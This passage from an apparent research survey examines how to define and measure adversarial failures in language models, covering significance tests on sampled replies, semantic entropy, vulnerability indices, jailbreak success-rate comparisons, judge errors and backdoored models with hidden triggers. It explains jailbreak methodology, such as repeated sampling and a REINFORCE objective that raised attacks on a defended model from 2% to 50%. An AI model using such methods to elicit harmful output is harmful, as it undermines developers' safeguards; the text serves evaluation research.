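If the original question got four yes replies and the altered one got four no replies, the observed divergence is 1. Only two of the 70 divisions reach it, so the exact p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. If each question got two of each reply, the observed divergence is 0.021, and 38 of the 70 divisions are at least as large. The p-value is 38/70, or about 0.54, so the test correctly gives no evidence of a shift.

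Detecting even a complete switch from yes to no at the 0.05 level takes at least four replies to each version of the question. With three, the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Smaller shifts need far more replies. A standard test of two proportions needs about 110 replies to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting perturbation B at the same level.

### What the similarity function has to do

The choice of s determines which changes the test can detect. The next table gives the expected similarities in the dinner example, first with a function that matches only identical wording and then with one that matches responses that give the same answer.

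| s is 1 for | Within the original replies | Original against A | Original against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | 0.340 | 0.205 | 0.334 |
| The same answer | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.508 |

The first function detects a large difference under perturbation A and almost none under B. The second correctly detects no difference under A and a clear one under B.

Rauba and colleagues hold that a significant result implies a detectable shift in meaning. But the p-value only limits false alarms when the two output distributions are identical, and under perturbation A they aren't. If the embeddings respond to wording at all, a large enough sample will make A significant too. The significance test only guards against chance differences, so the evaluator has to rely on the similarity function to discount harmless rewording.

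### A blind spot when the model is undecided

The test also has a weakness that does not depend on the quality of the similarity function. The following calculation is not from the paper. Suppose that the model says yes with probability p to the original question and with probability q to the altered one, and that s is again 1 for the same answer and 0 otherwise. The expected similarity of two original replies is p² + (1 − p)², and the expected similarity of an original reply and an altered one is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The difference between them is

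(p − q)(2p − 1).

If p is 0.5, this is 0 whatever q is. Half of the original replies say yes and half say no, so any new reply agrees with half of them. An attack could turn a model that answers yes half the time into one that always refuses, and P₀ and P₁ would still be the same on average. The test could then detect the change only through a chance imbalance in the sample, and drawing more replies would not make it reliable. With 100 replies to each question, split 50–50 before the attack and unanimous after it, the average similarity is 0.495 within the original set and 0.500 across the sets.

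Similarities between real embeddings take many values, so the cancellation will rarely be exact. The cancellation still matters for adversarial examples, because an undecided model is probably the easiest to push towards one answer.

The remedy is to include the similarities within the altered set as well. Adding the two within-set averages and subtracting twice the average across the sets gives

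[p² + (1 − p)²] + [q² + (1 − q)²] − 2[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = 2(p − q)²,

which is 0 only if p and q are equal. For perturbation B it is 0.065. With more than two possible meanings, the same calculation gives the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities of each meaning. *AgentProv* (2026) uses a statistic of this kind to check whether a company that sells access to a language model is running the model it advertises. It compares how often the model chooses each of several tools, and its similarity function is 1 only if two responses come from the same prompt template and choose the same option.

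Rauba and colleagues also use a distance with all three terms, the energy distance, in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025). They replace one word of a prompt at a time with a close neighbour to find out which words affect the replies most.

### What the experiments found

In their main case study, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question, then asked it again after an instruction to act in a certain role. They expected only the non-medical roles to change the replies. The table gives T for four of the models, with an asterisk where p was below 0.05.

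| Role | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.41* |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24* |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.30* |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Comedian | 0.32* | 0.24 | 0.36* | 0.23 |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.26* | 0.31* | 0.18 |
| Reviewer for an AI conference | 0.28* | 0.28* | 0.30* | 0.19 |
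| Child | 0.27 | 0.33* | 0.19 | 0.14 |

They conclude that the large models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, behave as expected and that the smaller ones do not. Gemma's results support the conclusion about smaller models, since it reacted to three medical roles and none of the others. Llama's results contradict it, since Llama did not react to any medical role and reacted to three of the other four, which matches GPT-3.5 and is better than GPT-4.

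Rauba and colleagues don't report k for any of their experiments, which makes the non-significant results hard to interpret. A value of T around 0.20 may reflect chance differences between two samples of the size they used, or a real shift that the samples were too small to confirm.

The comparison between models used GPT-4's replies as the original set and another model's replies to the same questions as the altered set. Only Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM-135M differed significantly from GPT-4, both with a p-value of 0.02. Gemma-2-9B had a p-value of 0.67, and GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, had one of 0.10. Few people would accept that GPT-2 answers questions as GPT-4 does, so the test probably lacked the power to detect the difference.

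Related tests have the same problem. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) also compares two sets of sampled texts, to find out which model a service is running, and by default counts matching tokens at each position. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested whether this method could detect a provider secretly replacing small models with compressed versions. The method detected the replacement less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which is its false alarm rate.

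In another case study, models gave advice on heart disease for an invented patient. Some changes to the patient's details, such as a new name, should have left the advice alone, while others, such as a different cholesterol level, should have affected it. Rauba and colleagues measured how well the p-values separated the two kinds of change. The area under the curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance, was 0.65 for Mistral-7B, 0.56 for Phi-3-mini and 0.43 for MagicPrompt, a small model that writes prompts for an image generator. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, the test detected between 2% and 23% of the changes that should have affected the advice, depending on the model, with GPT-3.5 at 4%. The researchers treat a low score as a fault of the model, which may indeed have failed to adapt its advice. But the test may also have missed real changes in the advice,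 since a new recommendation can be one line in a long reply that otherwise stays the same.

Paraphrases are closer to an adversarial test than roles or patient records are. In *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, Rauba and colleagues found that paraphrasing a question produced a significant shift 5% of the time for GPT-3.5, 15% for GPT-4 and 45% for MagicPrompt. A significance threshold of 0.05 produces about 5% false alarms, so the GPT-3.5 result is what one would expect if paraphrases never affected the model.

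They read the results as showing that more advanced models are more robust. GPT-2 is again an awkward case, because its share of significant shifts (18%) was lower than those of Llama-3.1-8B (25%) and Gemma-2-9B (33%). If a model's replies to the same question already vary wildly, a paraphrase has to change them a great deal for the shift to be significant. A low share can therefore mean either that a model is stable or that it is erratic.

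### Sorting replies into meaning classes

An evaluator can also sort the replies into meaning classes and compare how often each class occurs. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn et al., 2023) proposes putting two replies in the same class when each *entails* the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which labels pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, can apply this rule automatically.

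Kuhn and colleagues wanted to measure how uncertain a model is about its answer. They sample several replies to one question, sort them into classes by two-way entailment, add up the probabilities within each class to get P(c), and calculate the *semantic entropy*:

H = −Σ P(c) log P(c).

The entropy is 0 if every reply means the same thing, and it rises as the probability spreads over more meanings. Farquhar and colleagues published a journal version in 2024. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains that they group the replies to separate uncertainty about meaning from uncertainty about wording.

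In the dinner example, the semantic entropy is 0.611 nats for the original question and for perturbation A, and 0.692 for B, so it stays the same under the rewording and rises with the real change. But it describes the replies to only one input, and two very different sets of replies can have the same entropy. If an attack lowered the chance of acceptance from 0.70 to 0.30, the entropy would still be 0.611, although the model would now usually decline. To detect a shift, the evaluator should keep the classes and compare P(c) with the corresponding probabilities for the altered input, for example by summing the squared differences.

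Two-way entailment separates replies that differ only in an added detail. "Yes, I'm free, and I'll bring wine" entails "Yes, I'm free", but not the other way round, so the two replies belong to different classes. A typing error that led the model to mention wine more often would count as a shift in meaning. That is literally correct, but an evaluator who cares only whether the model accepts the invitation would want both replies in one class. The rule also needs the question as context, because "Sure, Friday works" and "Yes, I'm free" are equivalent only as answers to an invitation for Friday.

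Automatic sorting is also imperfect. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared several methods with classes that a person had assigned: two-way entailment judged by a language model, two-way entailment judged by an NLI model, and grouping by embeddings. On three measures of agreement, for which 1 is a perfect match, all scored between 0.60 and 0.89, and none was clearly the best. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) tries to limit the effect of single errors. A language model judges which pairs of replies are equivalent, and spectral clustering then forms the groups from all the judgements together.

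Some sorting errors do more harm than others. If the judge misreads 10% of acceptances as refusals and 10% of refusals as acceptances, the shift under perturbation B shrinks from 18 percentage points to 14.4, and the evaluator needs more replies to detect it. If the judge instead puts "Sure, Friday works" in a separate class, perturbation A again triggers a false alarm, and collecting more replies makes that false alarm more likely.

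### Significant, large and harmful shifts

A significant result means that a shift probably exists, but the shift may be small, because significance depends on the number of replies as well as the size of the change. If a typing error lowered the chance of acceptance from 70% to 69%, about 33,000 replies to each version would usually be enough to detect the difference. Almost any edit changes a model's probabilities slightly, so with enough replies almost any edit would count as adversarial under this definition.

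Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama-3-8B whether the statistician RA Fisher was great, and then asked again with his name written "R.A. Fisher". With 168,700 replies to each question, the share of yes answers was 87.0% for the first and 94.8% for the second, and the p-value was close to 0. The dots may not explain the whole gap, because the paper's text and figure caption word the second question differently, and one version asks whether he was "a great man". The gap of 7.8 percentage points is also large enough that about 210 replies to each question would usually reveal it. But Acharyya and colleagues are right that a user would not want a test to report a difference because of two dots. They also tried free text, asking Gemma-2-2B to describe why Fisher was a great statistician and comparing the embeddings of 100 replies to each spelling.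 The test still rejected equality too often for their purposes.

They propose comparing the altered question with a whole set of questions that the user regards as equivalent. For yes-or-no answers, the evaluator estimates the probability of yes for each of m equivalent questions, p̂₁ to p̂ₘ, and for the altered question, p̂'. The test reports a change only if the nearest of them is more than ε away:

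min |p̂ⱼ − p̂'| > ε.

For the Fisher question, they built the equivalent set by varying his title, the spelling of his name and a few other words. In one run, the estimated probabilities of yes ranged from 0.898 to 1, and ε was 0.085, so an altered question would have to lower the probability below roughly 0.81 to count as different. The new test greatly reduced the unwanted rejections caused by the dots and still detected the change from "statistician" to "eugenicist". It took more than 20 million replies in total and cost about $200.

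This test suits someone who wants to know whether two questions differ in substance, but it is a poor definition of an adversarial example because it can treat the instability that an attacker exploits as normal. If a model is unstable, its probabilities will vary widely across equivalent questions, and the test will accept any new question whose probability falls within that range. In the dinner example, an evaluator would include both typing errors in the equivalent set, because neither changes what the user is asking. The accepted probabilities would then run from 0.52 to 0.70, and perturbation B could never count as a failure.

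A simpler solution is to choose the smallest shift that matters before collecting any replies, and then to report the measured shift with a margin of error. Suppose the model accepts in 77 of 110 replies to the original question and in 57 of 110 replies to the altered one. The difference is statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 6 to 31 percentage points. An evaluator who had decided to ignore drops of less than 10 points could not yet conclude that the model had failed.

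The case studies show that a shift can easily be statistically significant but small. When Rauba and colleagues repeated the role experiment with the energy distance in place of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, every medical role became significant. Yet acting as a doctor moved the replies by only 0.01, against 0.11 for a comedian and 0.14 for a child. All eight roles were also significant with three other embedding models. A small effect is plausible, since an instruction to act as a doctor may well change medical advice a little. But the original finding, that medical roles leave the replies unchanged, depended on using a less sensitive measure.

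A large shift can be harmless. A child's explanation of a medical problem should differ from a doctor's, so a model whose answers change when it is told to play a child is following its instructions. Like adversarial gain, the distance doesn't measure the direction of the shift, so an edit that makes insults rarer can score as high as one that makes them more common.

Attackers further complicate the statistics because they try many edits and keep the one that works best. If someone tests 1,000 harmless edits at the 0.05 level, about 50 will appear to succeed. Rauba and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each edit would need a p-value below 0.00005. A permutation test needs at least 20,000 shuffles to produce a value that low. With the correction, detecting a shift like B with the same reliability takes only about three times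 as many replies per edit. Instead of correcting the threshold, the evaluator can draw fresh replies for the winning edit and test it once.

### Shifts in rare replies

Sampling works worst for rare replies. Suppose again that the probability of an insult rises from 0.001 to 0.02. With 100 replies to each version of the question, the replies to the altered version have a 13% chance of containing no insult. If the replies to the original contain none, those to the altered version must contain at least six for Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, to give a p-value below 0.05. The probability of six or more is less than 2%.

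Comparing whole distributions of meanings also gives little weight to the insult, as the KL divergence did. If the two classes are insults and everything else, the sum of squared differences is 2 × 0.019², or about 0.0007. For perturbation B it was 0.065, about 90 times as much, yet many developers would consider the extra insults more serious. The chance that a rare reply appears at least once grows with the number of users, so a shift too small to detect in 100 test replies can still cause harm in a public product.

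Other methods can estimate small probabilities with fewer samples. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes importance sampling, in which the evaluator draws inputs that make the rare output more likely, then gives each result less weight to correct for this. One version uses the network's gradients to find such inputs, so it requires access to the model's internals. The estimate is also an average over a range of inputs, so it can be low even if the model often replies to one particular question with an insult.

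## Failure as an output that is never acceptable

A developer can define failure directly by naming the outputs that the model should never produce, called the *unacceptable set*. Any input that elicits one of these outputs is adversarial. In the film example, the set might contain only "What a stupid question." An evaluator can then test each input without comparing the model's reply with its reply to an original question.

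This definition avoids most of the problems with the others. Nobody has to choose a reference reply or decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and the change to the input doesn't have to be small. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack on an image classifier, because the correct label depends on the picture. Researchers therefore limited how far an attacker could change the picture. That limit has no purpose if a text is harmful whatever the prompt was. The definition also matches what developers want to prevent. A company that runs a public chatbot usually cares more about whether anyone can get it to explain how to make a weapon than about whether a typing error changes its film recommendations.

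The price is that someone has to say what belongs in the set, and harm has no formal definition.

### Maloyan's vulnerability index

Maloyan turns the idea into a number. Write B for the unacceptable set and a for an attack, meaning any rule that turns an ordinary input x into another input a(x). Let h be the model together with a fixed decoding rule, so that h(a(x)) is a single reply. The vulnerability index is

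V(h) = average over x and a of [1 if h(a(x)) is in B, otherwise 0].

For a model f that samples its replies, he replaces the 1 or 0 with a probability:

V(f) = average over x and a of P(y is in B | a(x)).

V(h) is the share of attacked inputs whose single decoded reply is unacceptable, and V(f) is the average chance that a sampled reply is unacceptable. Maloyan notes that the two can differ, and he uses greedy decoding by default because it gives reproducible results.

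Either V(h) or V(f) can be larger. The insult about the film has a probability of 0.01, but greedy decoding always recommends the film, so for that question V(h) is 0 and V(f) is 0.01. Another model might open with "What" 10% of the time, always complete the insult after it, and divide the other 90% equally among 90 polite opening words. Greedy decoding would then always select "What", the most probable opening, and produce the insult, so V(h) would be 1 and V(f) would be 0.10.

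The index is an average over attacks, so it depends on which attacks the evaluator includes. If one attack in 100 always works and the rest never do, the index is 0.01, but an attacker who knows which one works will always succeed. Maloyan also defines each attack's risk as its success probability multiplied by the severity of the consequences, and measures robustness by the attack with the highest risk. This worst case better indicates what a determined attacker can do, though an evaluator can compute it only over the attacks that someone has thought of.

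Maloyan proves a link between this definition and stability. If the model never gives an unacceptable reply to an ordinary input, an unacceptable reply to an altered input must differ from the reply to the original. For small alterations, V(h) is therefore at most the share of inputs whose decoded reply some permitted alteration can change. If the model already fails on a share β of ordinary inputs, this upper limit rises by β. The limit is useful for a model that outputs a short verdict but almost useless for free text, because almost any edit can change some word of the reply. It also doesn't apply to attacks that rewrite the whole prompt.

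### One reply or a hundred

If each reply has a probability p of being unacceptable and the replies are independent, the probability of at least one unacceptable reply among K is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

With p = 0.01 and K = 100, the probability of at least one insult is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. So if 100 people ask the film question and the model samples its replies, it will probably insult at least one of them. The same question causes no failure under greedy decoding, or under a majority rule that would call the input adversarial only if most replies were insults.

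The right measure of failure depends on the harm. An insult hurts the person who receives it, so the developer should care about the rate of insults per reply, which gives the expected number of insulted users. A user seeking dangerous instructions can ask 100 times and needs only one usable answer, so the chance of at least one failure across those attempts is more relevant.

A strict reading of the definition doesn't work for sampled replies. Unless the decoding rule excludes unlikely tokens, a language model gives every possible text some probability, so any input can elicit any unacceptable output. The definition therefore needs a minimum probability of failure. A developer might call an input adversarial if it has at least an even chance of causing a failure within 100 replies, or about a 0.7% chance per reply. The correctly typed film question would then count as adversarial, although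 nobody has tampered with it.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar result with a real model. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat exactly as written. With one reply per request, none of their three evaluation procedures found a success. They then drew 100 replies to each request at a temperature of 0.8. (Temperature controls how random sampling is, and 0.8 is the default in Ollama, a program for running models.) A language model acting as judge found at least one harmful reply for 50% of the requests, while an informal check by hand found one for about 42%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made harmful replies rare without ruling them out. They leave this as a hypothesis because more sampling also produces more incoherent text that the judge can mistake for a harmful reply.

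An average rate per reply isn't enough to predict such results. Suppose a benchmark has 100 requests and 1% of all replies are unacceptable. If every request has a 1% chance of an unacceptable reply, about 63 requests will get at least one in 100 replies. If one request always gets an unacceptable reply and the other 99 never do, only that one request will fail. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a real case of this with Llama 2 chat models. They drew 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each of 49 decoding settings. The share of replies that were unacceptable stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one unacceptable reply rose with temperature. Raising the temperature made unacceptable replies less likely for many requests, but for others it raised the chance from almost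 zero to slightly above it, which made at least one unacceptable reply in 49 much more likely.

### From lists of insults to safety benchmarks

The search for forbidden outputs in dialogue models goes back at least to 2018. In *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, He and Glass (2018) wrote roughly 200 sentences that a well-behaved model should never produce, such as "shut up", and extended the list to 1,000 with simple variations. They then searched for messages that would make a model give these replies. They called such a message a *trigger input* rather than an adversarial example because it did not have to resemble any real message in the data.

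He and Glass used three criteria for counting a forbidden sentence as found. The strictest required the model to produce the sentence with greedy decoding. The other two concern sampling, and their threshold is the average log-probability that the model gives to a word in real replies. One required the sentence's words to reach this threshold on average, and the other required every word to reach it. The table gives the share of the list that they found for one type of model. For the two sampling criteria, the message also had to be about as probable as ordinary user messages.

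| Training data | Greedy decoding | Words on average | Every word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu technical support | 0% | 49.2% | 10.2% |
| Switchboard telephone calls | 0% | 19.6% | 0% |
| Film subtitles | 6.6% | 60.8% | 9.8% |

A weak search probably doesn't explain the zeros for greedy decoding on the two politer datasets, because the same search found inputs that produced 82.8% of 500 ordinary replies the Ubuntu model was known to give. He and Glass conclude that the models are robust under greedy decoding, with the drawback that their replies are very common and boring. They also conclude that some plausible messages make forbidden replies more probable than proper ones.

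The second conclusion is true per word, but it is easy to misread. The Ubuntu model's threshold is a probability of about 1 in 51 per word. The reply "shut up" has three tokens, including the end marker, so it could pass with a total probability of about 1 in 130,000, and a user might never see it. The danger comes from the combined probability of the many ways of being rude, which V(f) includes but a test of one sentence at a time does not.

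He and Glass attribute the result to training, which taught these models what to say but not what to avoid. More than 70% of the sentences that passed the every-word test on Ubuntu never appeared in the training data.

Current safety benchmarks usually list harmful requests instead of harmful outputs. A judge, which may be a person or a program, reads the request and the reply and decides whether the reply complies. The *attack success rate* is commonly the share of requests for which the judge finds that at least one of up to K replies complies. Chouldechova and colleagues write the criterion as a function of both the reply and the request. The unacceptable set therefore contains pairs of a request and a reply rather than texts alone, so the definition depends on the input again.

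### The agreeing opening as a stand-in for harm

Searching for a failure is easier with a way to measure progress. The likelihood of a fixed text is one such measure, and attackers on older dialogue models used the likelihood of the reference reply in this way. Researchers therefore chose an opening that agrees to the request, such as "Sure, I can help you with that", and looked for inputs that made the model as likely as possible to produce it. They assumed that a model that begins by agreeing will go on to comply.

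For He and Glass, the target sentence was itself the failure. But an agreeing opening is an acceptable way to start a reply, so its probability is only indirect evidence of harm and can overstate or understate it.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, give an example in which the model Gemma 1.1 7B had a more than 60% chance of starting its reply with the chosen words, but then completed the reply harmlessly. The opposite error is also possible, because a model can begin a harmful reply with other words, or with no agreement at all.

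| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the agreeing opening | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Probability of harm after that opening | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Probability of harm after any other opening | 0 | 0.30 |
| Total probability of a harmful reply | 0.012 | 0.31 |

A search for the most probable opening would keep input 1 and discard input 2, even though input 2 is about 26 times as likely to produce harm. Log-likelihood error has the same fault, because it uses one fixed wording to represent everything the model might say.

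Geisler and colleagues replace the opening with an average over the model's replies. An attack should find the input x' that maximises

average over y drawn from p(· | x') of R(y, x'),

where R scores how harmful reply y is. If R is the correct probability that y is harmful, the average is simply the probability of a harmful reply to x'. With a score of 1 or 0, it is Maloyan's V(f) for a single input. The older objective is a special case in which the only reply considered is the fixed opening, with a score of 1.

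They compared the two objectives on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, while keeping the search procedure and its other settings the same. The new objective roughly doubled the success rate on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. On a version of Llama 3 with a defence called circuit breaking, the rate rose from 2% to 50%. It would have been badly wrong to treat the 2% as a measure of the defended model's robustness, because the low rate was mostly due to the poor choice of target. The 50% is also only a lower limit on what attackers can achieve, since a better search might succeed more often.

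The new objective relies on the harm score being accurate. The search also estimates the average from at most four replies at a time, so it is unlikely to detect a harmful reply that appears once in 100 samples.

### What the unacceptable set leaves out

The definition doesn't count a bad reply unless someone has forbidden it. In the dinner example, all four replies are polite, so the vulnerability is 0 for the original question and for both typing errors, even though perturbation B lowers the chance of acceptance from 0.70 to 0.52. In the film example, the paraphrase turns a recommendation into a warning, but the probability of the insult is 0.01 in every column, so the index doesn't change.

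If a developer adds false statements to the set of unacceptable outputs, whether a reply belongs in the set can depend on the question, because "It is safe for children" is true of some medicines and false of others. Contradictions are even harder to include, because the set would have to contain whole conversations. If a model tells a user on Monday that a medicine is safe with alcohol and on Tuesday that it isn't, an evaluator who reads one reply at a time may find nothing wrong with either.

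Evasive replies make a model look better. A model that refuses every request has a vulnerability of 0 but is useless, so Rando and colleagues argue that any evaluation must also account for usefulness. Partial compliance is also hard to classify. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes a grey area between outright refusal, agreement followed by incorrect content, and explicitly harmful content. A reply that agrees to give dangerous instructions but gets them wrong might count as a policy failure but not as a source of harm.

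Other inputs meet the definition too easily. Rando and colleagues mention a prompt in which the user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The output is in the unacceptable set, but the user learns nothing new and the output reveals no interesting weakness in the model. An evaluator could exclude text that the user supplied, but that requires comparing the output with the input, which the definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

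Translation raises the same problem, as He and Glass recognised. "I will kill you" is a terrible reply from a support agent but may be the correct translation of a line in a novel. Some entries on their list are doubtful even in dialogue, such as "well that's enough", which could be a polite answer to someone pouring coffee. So only a fairly small class of texts, such as working instructions for a serious crime, is unacceptable whatever the input. Insults and threats can be ruled out for every input only after the developer has decided what the system is for.

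Even lists of harmful requests contain items that don't belong there. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written to compare attacks, each meant to violate a provider's usage policy. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, two clearly did not, and seven were borderline. When a model answers such requests, a high attack success rate may show only that the model is being helpful.

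Policies also differ between developers. Schwinn and colleagues note that some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some models were never meant to refuse it and will do it without any attack. An overall score then mixes a model's resistance to attack with its developer's decisions about what to allow. Schwinn and colleagues recommend testing particular kinds of harm separately.

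### Comparing attack success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each must estimate its quantity accurately. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial, where nobody would call a new treatment better because more patients survived two years with it than survived three years with the old one.

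Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack on Llama 2 13B and 31% for a rival. The rival had one reply per request, while their own attack had 392, from which a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. If each reply to a request has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 succeeds, so the gap between 89% and 31% doesn't show which attack is more effective.

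A fair baseline is to repeat the unaltered request as many times as the attack is allowed to try. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with Chu and colleagues' 160 requests, drawing 50 replies to each from Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 2.0. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attacks in the earlier comparison had scored 88%, and most had scored below 60%. The judges were not identical, 2.0 is an unusually high temperature, and some of the requests were harmless, so the 83% does not measure danger. But it suggests that much of the apparent success of some attacks may come from the number of attempts.

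The number of attempts allowed can even change which of two attacks ranks higher. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on the model Vicuna-7B. One was allowed up to 25 replies per request and succeeded on 64% of the requests, while the other was allowed one reply and succeeded on 32%. When both were allowed up to five, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. The new limit also gave the first attack fewer starting points for its search, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

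The success criterion has an equally large effect. Nguyen and colleagues scored attacks on three models in three ways: by checking that the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusals, by using a trained classifier, and by having a language model rate how specific and convincing the reply was. One family of attacks, based on translation, succeeded in 96.0% of cases by the phrase list, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the language model. It ranked first of eight by the phrase list and the classifier, and last by the language model. In 31 of 50 replies that they reviewed, the attacked model had only translated the request back into English, which is neither a refusal nor an answer. The language model was not always stricter than the classifier, since for another attack it counted 37.3% of cases as successes and the classifier counted none.

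The judge's errors build up over repeated attempts, as real failures do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless replies 63% of the time. This may explain why, in the test with 100 replies to each unaltered request, the phrase list gave a success rate of 100% while the check by hand gave about 42%. Some of the replies were incoherent texts that happened to contain words from the request.

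Using the same judge throughout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Write α for the true success rate, t for the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and w for the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. With one reply per request, the expected measured rate is

tα + w(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example where two models each have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge labels 80% of each model's replies correctly. But the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46, because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two models. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack.

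Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the number of replies instead of giving it for one arbitrary number. Such a curve would separate a model that fails on half of the requests on the first attempt from one that fails on half only after 100 attempts. It wouldn't show which requests the model fails on. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the most successful version of an attack misses some requests on which other versions succeed. Two versions that each succeed on half of the requests may together succeed on anything from half to all of them. A developer who fixes only the failures behind the published rate could therefore leave the others in place.

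## Choosing tasks in which an error can be checked

A developer can list only a few outputs that are unacceptable in every context, and for most other outputs someone has to judge whether the model failed. Some researchers therefore doubt that a usable general definition of failure for free text is achievable. They recommend more work on narrower problems in which errors can be defined exactly.

### The case against a general definition

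Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since the field moved from image classifiers to language models. Developers of language models aim for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but people disagree about which replies have them, so whether an attack succeeded is partly a matter of opinion.

Attacks on language models also have no natural bound. Researchers who limited pixel changes in images to the same small amount could compare their results, because they were testing against the same attacker. An attacker who writes text can use role-play, very long prompts or a conversation over several turns, and one who has the model's weights can also retrain it. Retraining is a trivial attack on an image classifier, since it can just make the classifier inaccurate, but it is a real threat with a language model because the attacker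 wants a particular piece of information and doesn't care whether the model otherwise still works well.

Evaluation usually uses another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues consider this circular, because it leaves the vague task of defining harm to a second model. A defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score even if both models miss the same harmful replies. People are not always better judges, since someone without expertise can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

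These reasons suggest that a definition will be difficult, but they don't prove that none can work. They apply most strongly to harm. For example, one can measure a drop in the chance that a model accepts a dinner invitation without defining harm, though someone still has to decide whether the drop is an error.

Some researchers think that language models make the problem easier, because the developer only has to prevent certain outputs, whatever the prompt. Rando and colleagues reply that there are many ways to express the same dangerous knowledge, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions whose answers might each be acceptable.

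Others point out that newer models are harder to attack, or that filters and other safeguards around a model may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that the average case may have improved, but they see little progress in the worst case, because most models still produce harmful text under attack. They also warn that outsiders can't properly test complicated safeguards that companies keep secret.

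### Showing a danger and measuring progress

Rando and colleagues give two good reasons for adversarial research and want each paper to state which one applies. One is to reveal real security problems. A vague definition is good enough for this purpose if the potential harm is clear and immediate. For example, it is useful to know that someone can make a chatbot produce harmful instructions, even if nobody can measure the harm precisely.

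The other reason is to advance scientific understanding, which they think requires formal, well-defined problems. Such problems let researchers measure progress, compare methods and build on one another's results. They argue that if the field can't make progress on these problems, it has little hope of solving vaguer ones.

A single harmful reply that experts have confirmed is enough to show that an attack can work. But a claim that a new defence halves the attack success rate depends on how the evaluator defined success in every case.

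Schwinn and colleagues advise researchers to test kinds of harm separately. This could lead to a benchmark with a single narrow target, such as making the model use slurs, because slurs are much easier to detect than harm in general.

Researchers could compare attack algorithms by measuring how much each one raises the probability of a chosen text, such as an opening that agrees to the request or something harmless. Because the chosen text is the target of the search, its probability directly measures how well the search works. It would be a mistake to report that probability as a measure of danger, since Geisler and colleagues showed that an agreeing opening is a poor stand-in for harm.

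Their most useful example is a model trained to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. A program can check whether the reply contains the key, and the developers know that a successful input exists. With an ordinary language model, a failed attack could mean that the model is robust or that the search was weak. Image researchers could test their attacks by removing the limit on how much an attack could change the picture, since an attacker who can replace the whole picture should always succeed. That test doesn't work for language models, because even unlimited attacks often fail without a lot of human effort.

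When a model has a hidden trigger, a failed attack means that the search missed something. But the trigger shouldn't be too hard to find. An attacker without access to the weights could hardly be expected to find a random string of 20 letters, so failing to find it would reveal little about the quality of the search.

### Questions with known answers

Jia and Liang could define an error exactly because they asked questions with known answers and checked that the sentences they added didn't change those answers. The same approach works for mathematical and factual questions. It still requires some judgment, because a program has to find the answer in the model's reply.

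A manual audit in *SecOPD* (2026) found that only four of 46 apparent errors on mathematics questions were reasoning errors. The paper presents a defence against *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads while doing something else. The audit covered questions that the undefended model had answered correctly and the defended model had apparently got wrong. In 12 of them, the defended model's answer was right, but the scoring program had misread it or rejected its format. In 20, the final answer switched to an unrelated problem, and in 10 the model hadn't finished its answer properly.

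So about a quarter of the apparent damage came from scoring mistakes. These are easier to fix than disagreements about harm, because people who read the reply will usually agree on whether the answer is correct.

### Small changes and the lesson from images

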